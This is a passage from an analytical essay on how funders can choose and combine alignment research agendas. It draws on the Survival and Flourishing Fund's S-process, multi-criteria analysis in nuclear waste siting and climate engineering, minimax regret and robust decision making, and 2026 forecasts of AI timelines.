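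These results concern who applies and the resources selection takes, and do not show whether the funded research was better. To measure the effect of a grant itself, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared the winners and losers of a New Zealand funding lottery in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A comparison of so few people can detect only large effects.

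Critics object that a lottery leaves out reviewers' judgment of how a project builds on existing methods and problems. This is a good argument against drawing lots before review, but a much weaker one once reviewers have made that judgment and the remaining proposals are too close to rank.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, handles disagreement another way, by letting individual advisers direct money without needing the others to agree. In its *S-Process for making grant recommendations* (the "S" stands for simulation), the funders choose four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications and discuss them over several meetings.

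Each recommender states how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be, and the amount at which further money would have no value. In the simplest version, the value falls in a straight line between the two:

value of next dollar = value of first dollar × (1 − money received / amount at which value reaches zero)

The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender. The software then allocates simulated money in small increments, such as $1,000. Each increment goes to the recommender the funder currently values most, and then to the applicant that recommender currently values most.

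Suppose Ana and Ben are assessing three applicants, X, Y and Z. The table shows how much Ana and Ben each value the first dollar given to each applicant. They agree that no applicant could use more than $200,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The funder has $160,000 and values both recommenders equally, so they take turns and direct $80,000 each. Ana starts with X. Each additional dollar to X is worth less than the last, but the value doesn't fall to 6, the value of Y's first dollar, until X has $80,000. By then Ana has spent her whole share. Ben likewise gives his whole share to Z, so Y gets nothing, although it has the highest average and nobody objects to it.

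If the software instead followed the average of the two recommenders' curves, Y would get about $71,000, and X and Z about $45,000 each.

The funder can change the result by trusting one adviser more. Suppose the first dollar directed through Ana is worth 10 to the funder, the first through Ben is worth 5, and both values fall to zero at $200,000. Ana then directs $120,000 and Ben $40,000. Ana gives $95,000 to X and $25,000 to Y, because after X has received enough, another dollar to X is worth less to her than the first dollar to Y. Ben gives his $40,000 to Z.

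Applicants who can plausibly use more money also do better under these curves. If X persuaded Ana that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, its curve would fall half as fast. X would then get all of her $120,000, a gain of $25,000, even though its research was no better.

### What happened in 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three on each of two specialised tracks. They recommended $19.01 million in grants, including money for alignment research. The fund says the process generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than those that excite everyone.

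That year the fund also added a simulated recommender that followed the average of the real recommenders' curves. It directed $1.69 million, or about 9 per cent of the total. Two policy organisations, The Future Society ($97,000) and Pour Demain ($70,000), were recommended funding only through this average. The alignment research group Timaeus got $343,000 from the main track and nothing from the average. That may be because another dollar was worth less once the main track had funded Timaeus, so the zero does not imply a low average rating.

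A grant can be recommended even when some recommenders oppose it. The Charter Cities Institute received a $119,000 recommendation, although more than one recommender asked to disown it publicly. Tallinn, the funder, still has the final say.

### For and against backing champions

The argument for following one enthusiastic reviewer is strongest when a few successes account for most of the value. Suppose a funder can support 20 unusual projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing something worth 100, or 20 solid ones, each certain to produce something worth 3. The unusual projects are worth 100 in total on average, and the solid ones 60. But there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 unusual projects fail, so a funder who follows enthusiastic reviewers can choose the better strategy and still have nothing to show for it.

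An enthusiast may also know something the others don't. If Ana has spent years on X's method and Ben has read about it for an hour, averaging their scores loses most of what she knows.

Her enthusiasm may equally be a mistake, and selecting the highest rating makes this more likely. Suppose twelve recommenders rate a project from 0 to 10, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest rating will then be about 3.3 points too high on average. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it. The overestimate grows with the number of recommenders.

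The danger is greater with projects that could do harm, such as research that makes dangerous models easier to build. If each of twelve recommenders has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹² = 72 per cent. A majority would almost never make that mistake. A single supporter should therefore be enough to show that a project might be valuable, but not that it is safe. The panel can ask about harm separately and let any recommender with a specific concern send the project to further review.

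Personal ties also matter more when one person's support is enough. In a field as small as alignment, recommenders will often know the applicants and may, in good faith, overrate their friends' work. The S-process has conflict-of-interest rules, and in an earlier round recommenders could not direct money to applicants if they had a conflict. But a conflicted recommender can still praise the project to friends at other times.

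Whether to fund proposals that one reviewer champions or those that reviewers agree on depends largely on why reviewers disagree. Hesselberg and colleagues found that most disagreement was specific to the application, which could reflect either special knowledge or noise. Checking the champion's forecasts of near-term milestones would help distinguish them, and a good record would be a reason to let that reviewer direct more of the money.

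### Outcome data

The 2024 announcement lists who received money and for what purpose, but not the results, so it cannot show whether champions choose better than an average would. A fair test would need every recommender's curves for every applicant, including unfunded ones, and later assessments by people who do not know which recommenders supported which applicants. Recommenders are free to publish their own inputs, so some of this data may already be obtainable. Recipients of money directed by the simulated average recommender are a natural comparison group, although many also received money from the other tracks.

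Major successes are too rare to show quickly whether champion-backed or consensus projects produce more of them. If 5 per cent of champion-backed projects and 2 per cent of consensus projects became major successes, a funder would need nearly 600 grants of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the funder instead tracked a milestone that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other reached, it would need about 95 of each.

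## Multi-criteria analysis in nuclear waste, gene technology and climate engineering

For some large technological choices, governments and researchers have used fuller forms of MCDA than grant panels usually do. The options were unproven, and the people affected disagreed about what mattered. Four of these cases show whose values went into the rankings, and in two of them a government body then had to make a recommendation.

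### Five sites for nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to find somewhere to bury highly radioactive waste. The Department had to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them for "characterization", a detailed study that includes digging exploratory shafts. It first compared five sites in December 1984, using three simple scoring methods. According to the Department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985), reviewers objected that two of the methods lacked firm theoretical foundations and that the Department had not followed the accepted procedure for the third.

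The Department therefore carried out a formal analysis, which Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) later described in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*. Three of the five sites were in salt: Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. The other two were Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in tuff (a rock formed from volcanic ash), and Hanford in Washington State, in basalt.

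The Department of Energy (1986) set out the method in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization*. The criteria for the period after the repository closed were harm to health in the first 10,000 years and in the following 90,000. The criteria for the period before closure were safety, the environment, effects on local communities, and cost, and the analysts divided these into 14 measures. Six panels of technical specialists scored the sites. Four senior managers at the Department set the values, for example by deciding how much extra cost was as bad as one death. Neither group saw the other's judgments, which made it hard for either to steer the result.

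The managers treated a worker's death as equivalent to $1 million of extra cost and a death among the public to $4 million. With these and similar judgments, the analysts could express everything that happened before closure in millions of dollars. Lower figures are better, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Site | Health and safety | Environment and communities | Costs | Total |
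|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

The specialists expected all five sites to perform almost equally well after closure. On a scale where 0 meant just meeting the legal limits and 100 meant the lowest possible releases, the sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99. Hanford had the highest expected releases over 10,000 years, at about 0.2 per cent of the legal limit.

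The overall order was the same as in the table, with Yucca Mountain first and Hanford last. The Department's guidelines put safety after closure first, but the sites differed so little on it that it barely affected the order. Hanford came last however the analysts divided the weight between the periods before and after closure, and the order of the other four changed only when the period after closure had about 99.8 per cent of the weight. Costs determined the order almost entirely, because Hanford would cost $5.45 billion more than Yucca Mountain, while the largest difference between any two sites on all the other measures before closure was worth $158 million.

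### Why the Department recommended Hanford

In May 1986 the Department of Energy recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, the sites that had ranked first, third and last. Its *Recommendation By The Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites For Site Characterization* (1986) explains the choice. The Department left out costs because the guidelines put them among the least important considerations and the estimates were still very preliminary. Studying Hanford would also cost about as much as studying any other site, and the Department could consider the cost of building there later. Without costs, Hanford ranked first for the period before the repository's closure, followed by Yucca Mountain and Deaf Smith County.

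The Department also wanted different types of rock, so that a flaw common to one type could not rule out all three sites. Two of the three top-ranked sites were in salt. The analysts had scored each site separately, and they warned in their report that the three best sites might not make the best combination.

Diversity of rock type is a good reason to include Hanford, but it cannot explain why the Department chose Deaf Smith County over Richton Dome, since both are salt sites. The Department preferred Deaf Smith County because it stayed in the top three under most combinations of criteria, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth. Yet by the managers' own values, Deaf Smith County's advantage on everything except cost was worth only $10 million, and it was expected to cost $650 million more than Richton Dome.

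The argument about costs also goes further than the guidelines, since a consideration of low importance still has some weight. If costs stay in the table, Hanford reaches third place only when every other effect is given more than 70 times the weight the managers chose. With those weights, one death among the public would be equivalent to over $280 million.

The Department of Energy had a stronger case when it said that the cost estimates were uncertain, because experts have a poor record of forecasting energy costs. But its analysts had also tested the effect of this uncertainty. Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith County still ranked above Hanford if their repositories cost as much as the highest estimates and Hanford's cost stayed at its central estimate. Hanford overtook Richton Dome if Hanford's cost alone fell to its lowest estimate, but the analysts thought this very unlikely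 because building costs at different sites tend to rise and fall together.

The trade newsletter Exchange Monitor (1986) pointed out that the same three sites had led the preliminary ranking in 1984, although the Department had since adopted an entirely new method. Officials may have made up their minds early, or they may have applied the same guidelines to much the same evidence.

### The critics' reply

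In *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) judged the formal analysis well done but questioned some of its probabilities, scales and value trade-offs. They found the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing".

In *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, Keeney (1987) then compared combinations of sites, which the Department had not done. He estimated that a different set of three sites would have been better by the equivalent of $100 million to $400 million. Studying the sites one after another instead of all at once would have saved much more, $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion, mainly because the estimated cost of characterization had risen to $1 billion a site. The dispute over Hanford therefore involved a smaller sum than the decision to study three sites at once, which the ranking of sites did not address.

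Keeney had worked on the original analysis, so he had reason to defend formal methods. He also called for a more thorough study that would include the chance of finding a disqualifying flaw at each site. That chance matters a lot when sites are studied in sequence, because a flaw at the first site means delay.

Before the recommendation, a National Academy of Sciences board reviewed the formal analysis and noted that the ranking depended heavily on cost. It concluded that the method was mainly useful "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision". The Department of Energy quoted this to defend itself. The board's view supports treating the ranking as advice, but it does not support any particular reason for departing from it.

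In December 1987 Congress ended the comparison by naming Yucca Mountain as the first site to be characterized. The analysis had ranked Yucca Mountain first, but that does not show that Congress relied on the analysis.

### An overall judgment beside the scores

Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which worked from 2003 to 2006, faced the earlier question of whether to bury the waste deep underground or keep it in long-term storage. Its members ran a multi-criteria decision analysis and also compared the options as a whole, without adding up scores. Deep burial came out ahead both times, and the committee recommended it in 2006, with secure storage until a site was ready.

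This agreement gives some protection against badly chosen weights, because the overall judgment did not use them. It protects less against factual errors, because the same members took part in both exercises and had heard the same evidence. An alignment panel could copy the design with little extra work by asking each member for an overall ranking before showing anyone the totals. If the two rankings differ, the panel may have left out a criterion, or a member may have based the overall ranking on a single impressive result.

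### A map of separate rankings

In the 1990s, European regulators assessed genetically modified crops with a system that was meant to be cautious, but Stirling and Mayer point out in *Finding a Precautionary Approach to Technological Developments* that it did not win public confidence. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed multi-criteria mapping for this debate, and researchers have used it since 1997, according to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping software launched*. The method is a form of MCDA in which each participant produces their own complete ranking.

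In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) tried the method on oilseed rape modified to tolerate a herbicide. They thought regulators ignored many possible effects of such crops and routinely left out the social and cultural side of risk. Their twelve participants, who came from opposing sides of the debate, compared several ways of growing the modified crop with alternatives such as organic farming.

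In a mapping interview, the researcher supplies a basic list of options and the participant can add others. Participants choose their own criteria. They score each option twice on each criterion, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones, and explain the difference. They then weight the criteria, look at the resulting ranking and revise anything that seems wrong. The software calculates a weighted sum, as in ordinary MCDA, but the researchers publish each participant's results separately. Stirling and Mayer's study was a trial of the method, and no regulator had to act on it.

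The three hypothetical alignment agendas illustrate what such a map adds. Suppose two panelists, Nora and Sam, agree on the criteria and the scores. Nora gives weights of 0.3 to outer alignment, 0.6 to inner alignment and 0.1 to competitiveness. Sam gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Agenda | Outer | Inner | Competitiveness | Nora's total | Sam's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6–8 | 2–4 | 7–9 | 3.7–5.7 | 5.8–7.8 |
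| B | 4–5 | 6–8 | 6–8 | 5.4–7.1 | 5.6–7.4 |
| C | 6–8 | 3–9 | 1–3 | 3.7–8.1 | 2.4–5.2 |

Taking the middle of each range and averaging the two panelists gives B 6.4, A 5.8 and C 4.9. A funder who sees only these figures would drop C. The separate results show that C could be Nora's best option or her joint worst, and that most of this range comes from doubt about inner alignment. An experiment that resolved this doubt could settle her choice. It would make no difference to Sam, who scores C at its best below A or B at their worst. B does reasonably well with both panelists, which makes it a natural compromise.

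Interviews like these take time, but researchers can still use the method in large studies. In a European project on obesity policy, researchers in nine countries interviewed more than 180 people about 12 options, according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*.

### What earlier climate appraisals left out

Climate engineering, or geoengineering, means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Some proposals would remove carbon dioxide from the air, and others would reflect sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere.

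Rob Bellamy, who studies appraisals of geoengineering, explains in Carbon Brief's *How we can make good decisions about geoengineering* that researchers often compared geoengineering proposals only with one another, leaving out alternatives such as renewable power and greener lifestyles. They also tended to exclude the public and to hide social questions inside technical criteria. If an appraisal omits the best option, another ranks first, and readers can't tell from the scores that anything is missing.

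The choice of criteria had a similar effect. Many appraisals assumed that cutting emissions would not be enough and that the world might face a climate emergency. These assumptions favour fast, powerful methods such as spraying particles into the stratosphere. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, rated proposals on effectiveness, affordability, timeliness and safety. These criteria are reasonable, but they left out whether people would consent to a scheme and who would control it.

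In *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal* (2013), Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues used multi-criteria mapping to compare proposals for removing carbon and reflecting sunlight with other responses to climate change. Experts and stakeholders with a wide range of views appraised the options against criteria they chose themselves. They generally rated climate engineering lower than cutting emissions. A group of citizens from Norfolk reached much the same view in a parallel exercise.

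The earlier appraisals could still be right, because they answered a narrower question. Someone who believes that emissions cuts will fail still needs to know which form of climate engineering is least bad. The participants were a small, selected group, so their rankings are poor evidence of what experts or citizens in general think. But the comparison shows that rankings depend heavily on decisions made before anyone gives a score. An alignment panel favours some agendas from the start if it asks which could produce results within three years, or if it leaves out slowing AI development or restricting how developers use their systems.

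### Unsuitable methods in energy studies

Analysts took unusual care in these four cases. In *Proper and improper uses of MCDA methods in energy systems analysis*, Cinelli, Burgherr and colleagues (2022) examined more ordinary work, 56 published studies of energy technologies and policies. They described each study by 156 features, such as the type of scale and the meaning of the weights, and used their own software to check whether the chosen method suited those features. The method was unsuitable in 33 studies (59 per cent). The faults in the table total 41 because some studies had more than one.

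| Fault | Studies |
|---|---|
| Weights from AHP or a related method used in a different method | 14 |
| Grades such as low, medium and high treated as quantities | 8 |
| AHP or a related method used on scales without a meaningful zero | 5 |
| A ranking method used to sort options into classes | 5 |
| A method that produces scores used where an order would do | 5 |
| Weights of general importance used where exchange rates were needed | 2 |
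| Unnecessary rescaling of scores | 1 |
| Links between criteria ignored | 1 |

The most common fault arises because weights mean different things in different methods. They are exchange rates in a weighted sum, but more like numbers of votes in an outranking method. If two criteria with weights of 45 and 20 per cent favour an option, their combined 65 per cent is enough under a simple majority rule but not under a rule that requires 85 per cent. AHP weights are ratios of importance, so they are not necessarily correct for either method.

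The figure of 59 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because an analyst who calculates scores when only a ranking is needed does unnecessary work but may still rank the options correctly. Cinelli and colleagues did not recalculate any results, so nobody knows how many of the studies reached the wrong conclusion. They also had to assume or deduce about 11 per cent of the features, and they chose some studies for their uncommon methods. Even the best alternative method fitted some studies poorly. For one study of desalination plants, the recommended replacement matched only 17 of the 24 required features.

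On the other hand, the researchers excluded studies that described their methods too vaguely to assess, and these may well have been worse.

### One ranking or several

The first argument for a single ranking is that a funder has only one budget. If she receives twelve separate rankings, she still has to combine them, and she may do so in her head, where nobody can check her reasoning. The Department of Energy wanted a "more defensible" comparison of its sites for this reason. Its method left factual questions to technical experts and value judgments to policymakers, and made both sets of judgments public. Without the published ranking, costs and value of each trade-off, critics could not have shown what the Department had set aside in choosing Hanford.

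Analysts who publish a single ranking can also show how much it depends on the weights. In the nuclear waste analysis, Hanford came last however the weight was divided between the periods before and after closure, so publishing many people's views on how to divide it would have added very little.

Supporters of mapping can reply that such tests cover only what the analyst thinks of varying. The tests changed the value of a life, and some left out costs and environmental effects, but they all assumed that three sites would be studied at once, and that plan turned out to matter more than the ranking. The values had also been set by four managers from one office, although the decision would affect people in five states. Stirling and his colleagues therefore let participants question the options and criteria as well as the weights. In the University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping*, they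 say that "the participant should be in the driving seat", so that researchers and sponsors have less control over how the problem is framed.

With this freedom, a participant who divides one concern into four criteria will probably give it more weight, as in the experiments on splitting, and two participants who use different criteria may seem to disagree more than they do. Mapping also gives an eccentric opinion the same space as a well-informed one, so readers have to tell them apart themselves unless the researchers also test what the participants know.

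Whether to average panelists' judgments depends on whether they disagree about facts or values. If they disagree about facts, such as how often an inspection tool will work, pooling their estimates makes sense and may cancel out some errors. An average of their values, however, may represent nobody. For example, if half of a panel gives competitiveness a weight of 0.1 and the other half gives it 0.7, the average of 0.4 is a trade-off that every member rejects. An alignment panel could therefore pool its factual estimates and publish a separate ranking for each set of values that its members hold. Whoever is responsible for the funding can then choose one of those sets and endorse it by name.

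Case reports cannot show which format leads to better decisions. The Hanford case is enough to disprove the general claim that officials will follow a careful ranking because they asked for it. But nobody knows what the Department would have recommended without the analysis, or how Hanford would have performed as a repository. Most of the accounts also come from people who designed or ran the method they describe, and analysts have little reason to write up an exercise that everyone ignored.

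A funder with many review panels could run a fairer test by giving every panel the same scores, then showing a random half of the panels one combined ranking and the other half each member's ranking. The funder could then tell all the panels about a new experimental result and see which ones changed their recommendations for the agendas it affected.

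## Choosing a mix of agendas when probabilities are not agreed

The Department of Energy's analysts warned that the three nuclear waste sites that were best individually might not make the best set of three. Funders of alignment research have a similar problem. They usually support several agendas at once, and they can't work out how to divide the money from a ranking of single agendas.

### Why funders buy a mix

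The simplest reason to divide a budget is that returns diminish as an agenda receives more money. The S-process builds this into its curves. Suppose three agendas would produce benefits of 6, 5.33 and 4.67 if each received the whole budget, and quadrupling an agenda's money only doubles its benefit. Giving everything to the first agenda produces 6. If the benefits add up, dividing the money 42, 33 and 25 per cent produces 9.3.

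The value of a mix of agendas often differs from the sum of their separate values, because some agendas depend on each other. Suppose a proposal requires both a good training objective and a reliable way to check the trained model, and researchers have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each. The chance of having both is 25 per cent. A grant that raises one of the two chances to 70 per cent adds 10 percentage points, but a pair of grants that raises both adds 24, more than the 20 from summing their separate gains.

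Some agendas duplicate each other. If two inspection tools each have an independent 50 per cent chance of working, funding the second raises the chance of having at least one that works from 50 to 75 per cent. If both depend on the same assumption about how models store goals, they may fail together, in which case the second grant adds almost nothing. A panel that scores one agenda at a time misses these links. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2023) includes them in a model of energy research, where technologies can replace one another and research on one can improve another.

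Making small grants to several agendas can also help a funder learn which ones deserve more support. A funder who supports only one agenda finds out little about the rest.

### Regret in three scenarios

Experts may still disagree about which problem will matter most. Suppose a panel considers three scenarios. In the first, badly specified objectives cause most of the trouble. In the second, most of the trouble comes from models learning goals that differ from the objective. In the third, developers adopt only cheap methods. The table shows the hypothetical benefit of spending the whole budget on each agenda, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the gap between an agenda's benefit and the highest benefit available in that scenario.

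| Option | Bad objectives | Different learned goals | Only cheap methods | Average benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (0) | 2 (6) | 7 (0) | 6.0 | 6 |
| B | 4 (5) | 6 (2) | 6 (1) | 5.3 | 5 |
| C | 5 (4) | 8 (0) | 1 (6) | 4.7 | 6 |
| Half A, half C | 7 (2) | 5 (3) | 4 (3) | 5.3 | 3 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, A is best on average. The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities and selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Among the single agendas, that option is B, although B is not the best in any scenario.

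If returns are linear, so that half the money buys half the benefit, splitting the money between A and C lowers the largest regret further, to 3. The split that minimises it is about 38 per cent for A, 21 per cent for B and 41 per cent for C, which lowers it to 2.7.

The half-and-half mix halves the largest regret, but if the scenarios are equally likely, its average benefit is two-thirds of a point lower than A's. With linear returns and agreed probabilities, no mix has a higher average benefit than the best single agenda. A funder who is confident that the scenarios are equally likely and cares only about average benefit should therefore choose A. The case for mixing depends on diminishing returns, links between agendas, or distrust of the probabilities.

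### Robust decision making

A real decision involves far more than three scenarios. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. Instead of first agreeing on a forecast and then finding the best strategy for it, people start with some strategies and look for the futures in which each one fails:

1. The parties list their goals, the strategies they are considering, and the uncertainties that could affect the results.
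2. Analysts build a model that connects these, and run every strategy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each strategy does badly, often with software that looks for short descriptions, such as "costs fall slowly and damage is high".
4. The parties revise their strategies to deal with those failures, and the analysts run the tests again.

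An early application compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and no action. The analysts ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs through 1,611 futures that matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Strategies that included a tax consistently beat those that did not. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small or new technologies spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. Wrongly choosing the combination led to fairly small regret, compared with fairly large regret for wrongly choosing the tax alone. A computer search of the remaining inputs found no futures that would overturn this conclusion.

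The revised strategies often include a plan for responding to new evidence. In the three-agenda example, the funder could spend half the budget now, divided equally between A and C, and reserve the rest until an experiment shows whether learned goals are the main problem. She would then give the rest to C if they are and to A if they aren't. The benefits would be 8, 6.5 and 5.5 in the three scenarios, and the largest regret would be 1.5. But this assumes that the experiment is reliable and that money does as much good later as it does now. If delay halves the good the reserved money does, the largest regret rises to 3.5, and the funder would do better to divide everything between A and C immediately.

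### What an experiment is worth

A funder can also use the scenarios to find out which disagreements matter. Suppose the panel considers the first and third scenarios equally likely, and argues only about the probability p of the second. The average benefits are

A: 8 − 6p  B: 5 + p  C: 3 + 5p

A is best if p is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. B is best between 43 and 50 per cent, and C is best above that. Two experts who put p at 10 and 35 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement before choosing an agenda, because both should fund A. If they put p at 35 and 60 per cent, the first should fund A and the second should fund C.

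If the panel knew that the second scenario was false, finding out which of the other two was true would not affect this grant, because A is best in both.

The value of an experiment is how much it improves the decision. With equal probabilities, the funder would choose A and expect a benefit of 6. If she could first run a perfectly reliable experiment to find out whether the second scenario was true, she would choose C if it was and A if it wasn't, and expect a benefit of 8 either way. The experiment is therefore worth 2 points, so she should pay up to £2 million for it if she values a point at £1 million. If she put the probability of the second scenario at 10 per cent, the experiment would be worth only 0.6 points, because it would seldom change her choice.

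The experiment's value depends heavily on its reliability. If it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, its value drops from 2 points to 0.9. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing. A positive result would then raise the probability of the second scenario from 33 to 43 per cent. A would still be as good as B, so the funder would make the same choice whatever the result. A funder should therefore ask how reliable an experiment is likely to be before paying for it.

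### Energy research portfolios

*Robust portfolio decision analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) applies similar reasoning to public spending on energy research. It uses conflicting forecasts from three teams, based at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts and the Italian institute FEEM. Each team had separately asked experts how far research would improve solar power, nuclear power, carbon capture, liquid biofuels and electricity from biomass.

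Each of the five technologies could receive a low, medium or high research budget, giving 243 possible portfolios. Baker and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the cost of limiting global warming to about 2°C under 1,000 combinations of technology costs and efficiencies. They then calculated each portfolio's expected cost using each team's probabilities.

Next they discarded every portfolio that was "belief dominated", meaning that another portfolio was at least as good according to every team and better according to at least one. This left only 13 of the 243. The table shows the best of these under each of four decision rules, with expected costs in trillions of dollars. The last column, calculated from the published costs, gives the largest gap across the teams between a portfolio's cost and the lowest cost according to the same team.

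| Rule | Harvard | FEEM | UMass | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust UMass alone | 22.7 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| Weight the teams equally | 21.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 1.7 |
| Minimax regret | 21.5 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 1.4 |
| Best worst case | 21.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 4.9 |

The worst-case rule produces the largest regret of the four, although it looks cautious. FEEM's forecasts give the highest cost for every surviving portfolio, so the rule is based only on those forecasts and leaves out how much the choice would cost if UMass were right.

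All 13 surviving portfolios gave electricity from biomass a high budget, and none gave nuclear power a low one. People who trusted different teams could therefore agree on these decisions without settling their dispute. Baker and colleagues call a project that appears in every surviving portfolio "core", and one that appears in only some "borderline". They recommend directing further study at borderline projects, because ruling out one team's forecasts cannot remove a project from the core. But adding a fourth team with different forecasts could remove a core project, and if the teams disagree enough, every project may be borderline.

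Their study was a proof of concept. Each team had already combined its own experts' forecasts, so the analysis could not capture disagreement within a team. The Harvard team had not separated biofuels from biomass electricity, and Baker and colleagues assumed that its investment was split evenly between the two, which may have affected the most robust result. They also used only one economic model. Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, extended the approach to disagreement among models of climate impact. A related working paper, *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (2022), argues that averaging hides such disagreement and leaves decision-makers with less flexibility.

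An alignment panel could use the first step with little effort. It would list a few dozen ways to divide the budget, calculate the benefit of each using every expert's estimates, and discard the dominated ones. Any grant that appears in all the remaining options could go ahead while the experts continue to debate the other grants.

### Objections to scenarios and regret

Applications to AI policy are less developed. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for these methods in a fast-changing world, and *Rebooting AI Governance* proposes using them for AI. One reader of that proposal compared it with a project that planned to turn a map of hypotheses about AI risk into a model that estimates, for example, how likely a given approach is to prevent a catastrophe. Analysts could use such a model for robust decision making without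 settling on one set of probabilities, but many of its inputs would still come from the experts who disagree about those probabilities.

Critics object that the analyst's list of scenarios determines the result. In the three-agenda example, leaving out the scenario in which developers adopt only cheap methods changes the minimax regret choice from B to C. In a forum discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, the author accepted that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary, but replied that researchers have developed methods for finding relevant ones. The computer search in the carbon tax study is one example.

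Using probabilities does not avoid the problem, because leaving a scenario out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Equal probabilities also have a weakness that minimax regret lacks, which is that splitting a scenario into two versions with identical benefits can change the ranking. If somebody splits the second scenario this way, the regrets stay the same, but averaging over four equally likely scenarios gives A 5.0 and the other two agendas 5.5, so A drops from first place to last.

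Minimax regret can also reverse the ranking of two agendas when a third is added. Suppose a new agenda, E, offers benefits of 12, 0 and 0. Its largest regret is 8, so the rule would not choose it. But E raises the best result in the first scenario from 9 to 12, which increases B's largest regret from 5 to 8 while A's stays at 6. The rule now prefers A to B, although their benefits have not changed.

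Defenders can reply that E is relevant because it shows how much the funder could have achieved in the first scenario. That is convincing if she would blame herself for missing E, but much less so if she only wants to know whether A or B will do more good. She can avoid the reversal by setting an absolute standard, such as a benefit of at least 4 in every scenario. B and the half-and-half mix both meet this standard, whether or not E applies. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines this kind of rule, called robust satisficing, and how decision theory and voting theory might justify it. As with pass marks, the choice of standard can decide the result, since a standard of 5 would reject both options.

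Bayesians, who think that rational people should act on probabilities, object that every choice implies probabilities, even if the funder states none. In the example, the split with the lowest possible regret (38, 21 and 41 per cent) is as good as any other option on average if the three scenarios have probabilities of about 31, 45 and 24 per cent. They argue that a funder who does not believe these figures has no reason to act as if she did. The figures come entirely from the benefits in the table, so changing what the agendas can achieve would change what she appears to believe about the world.

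Baker and colleagues point out that minimax regret also has a formal justification, which drops some of the axioms behind expected utility and adds others. A more practical reply is that group members who hold very different probabilities can still accept a mix that none of them would regret much. The Bayesian argument is stronger for a single funder spending her own money. She can partly address it by calculating which probabilities would make her choice the best one and asking whether any of her experts finds them reasonable.

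### Slow agendas and faster AI progress

The three scenarios omit the arrival date of very capable AI, which matters most for agendas that need many years. Forecasts of this date moved quickly in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their group's scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automation of software engineering at an AI company from late 2029 to mid 2028.

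In November, all members of the same group forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, even the member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

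Suppose a slow agenda needs eight years and is worth 10 if it finishes before very capable systems arrive, but 1 if it doesn't. A fast agenda takes one year and is worth 3 in both cases. If a funder puts the chance that the systems arrive first at 40 per cent, the slow agenda is worth 6.4 on average, more than twice as much as the fast one. At 70 per cent it is worth 3.7, which is still more than the fast agenda, but above 78 per cent the fast agenda is worth more. Forecasts like November's can therefore remove most of the slow agenda's advantage, and someone who fully accepts them should move money towards work that can finish in a year or two.

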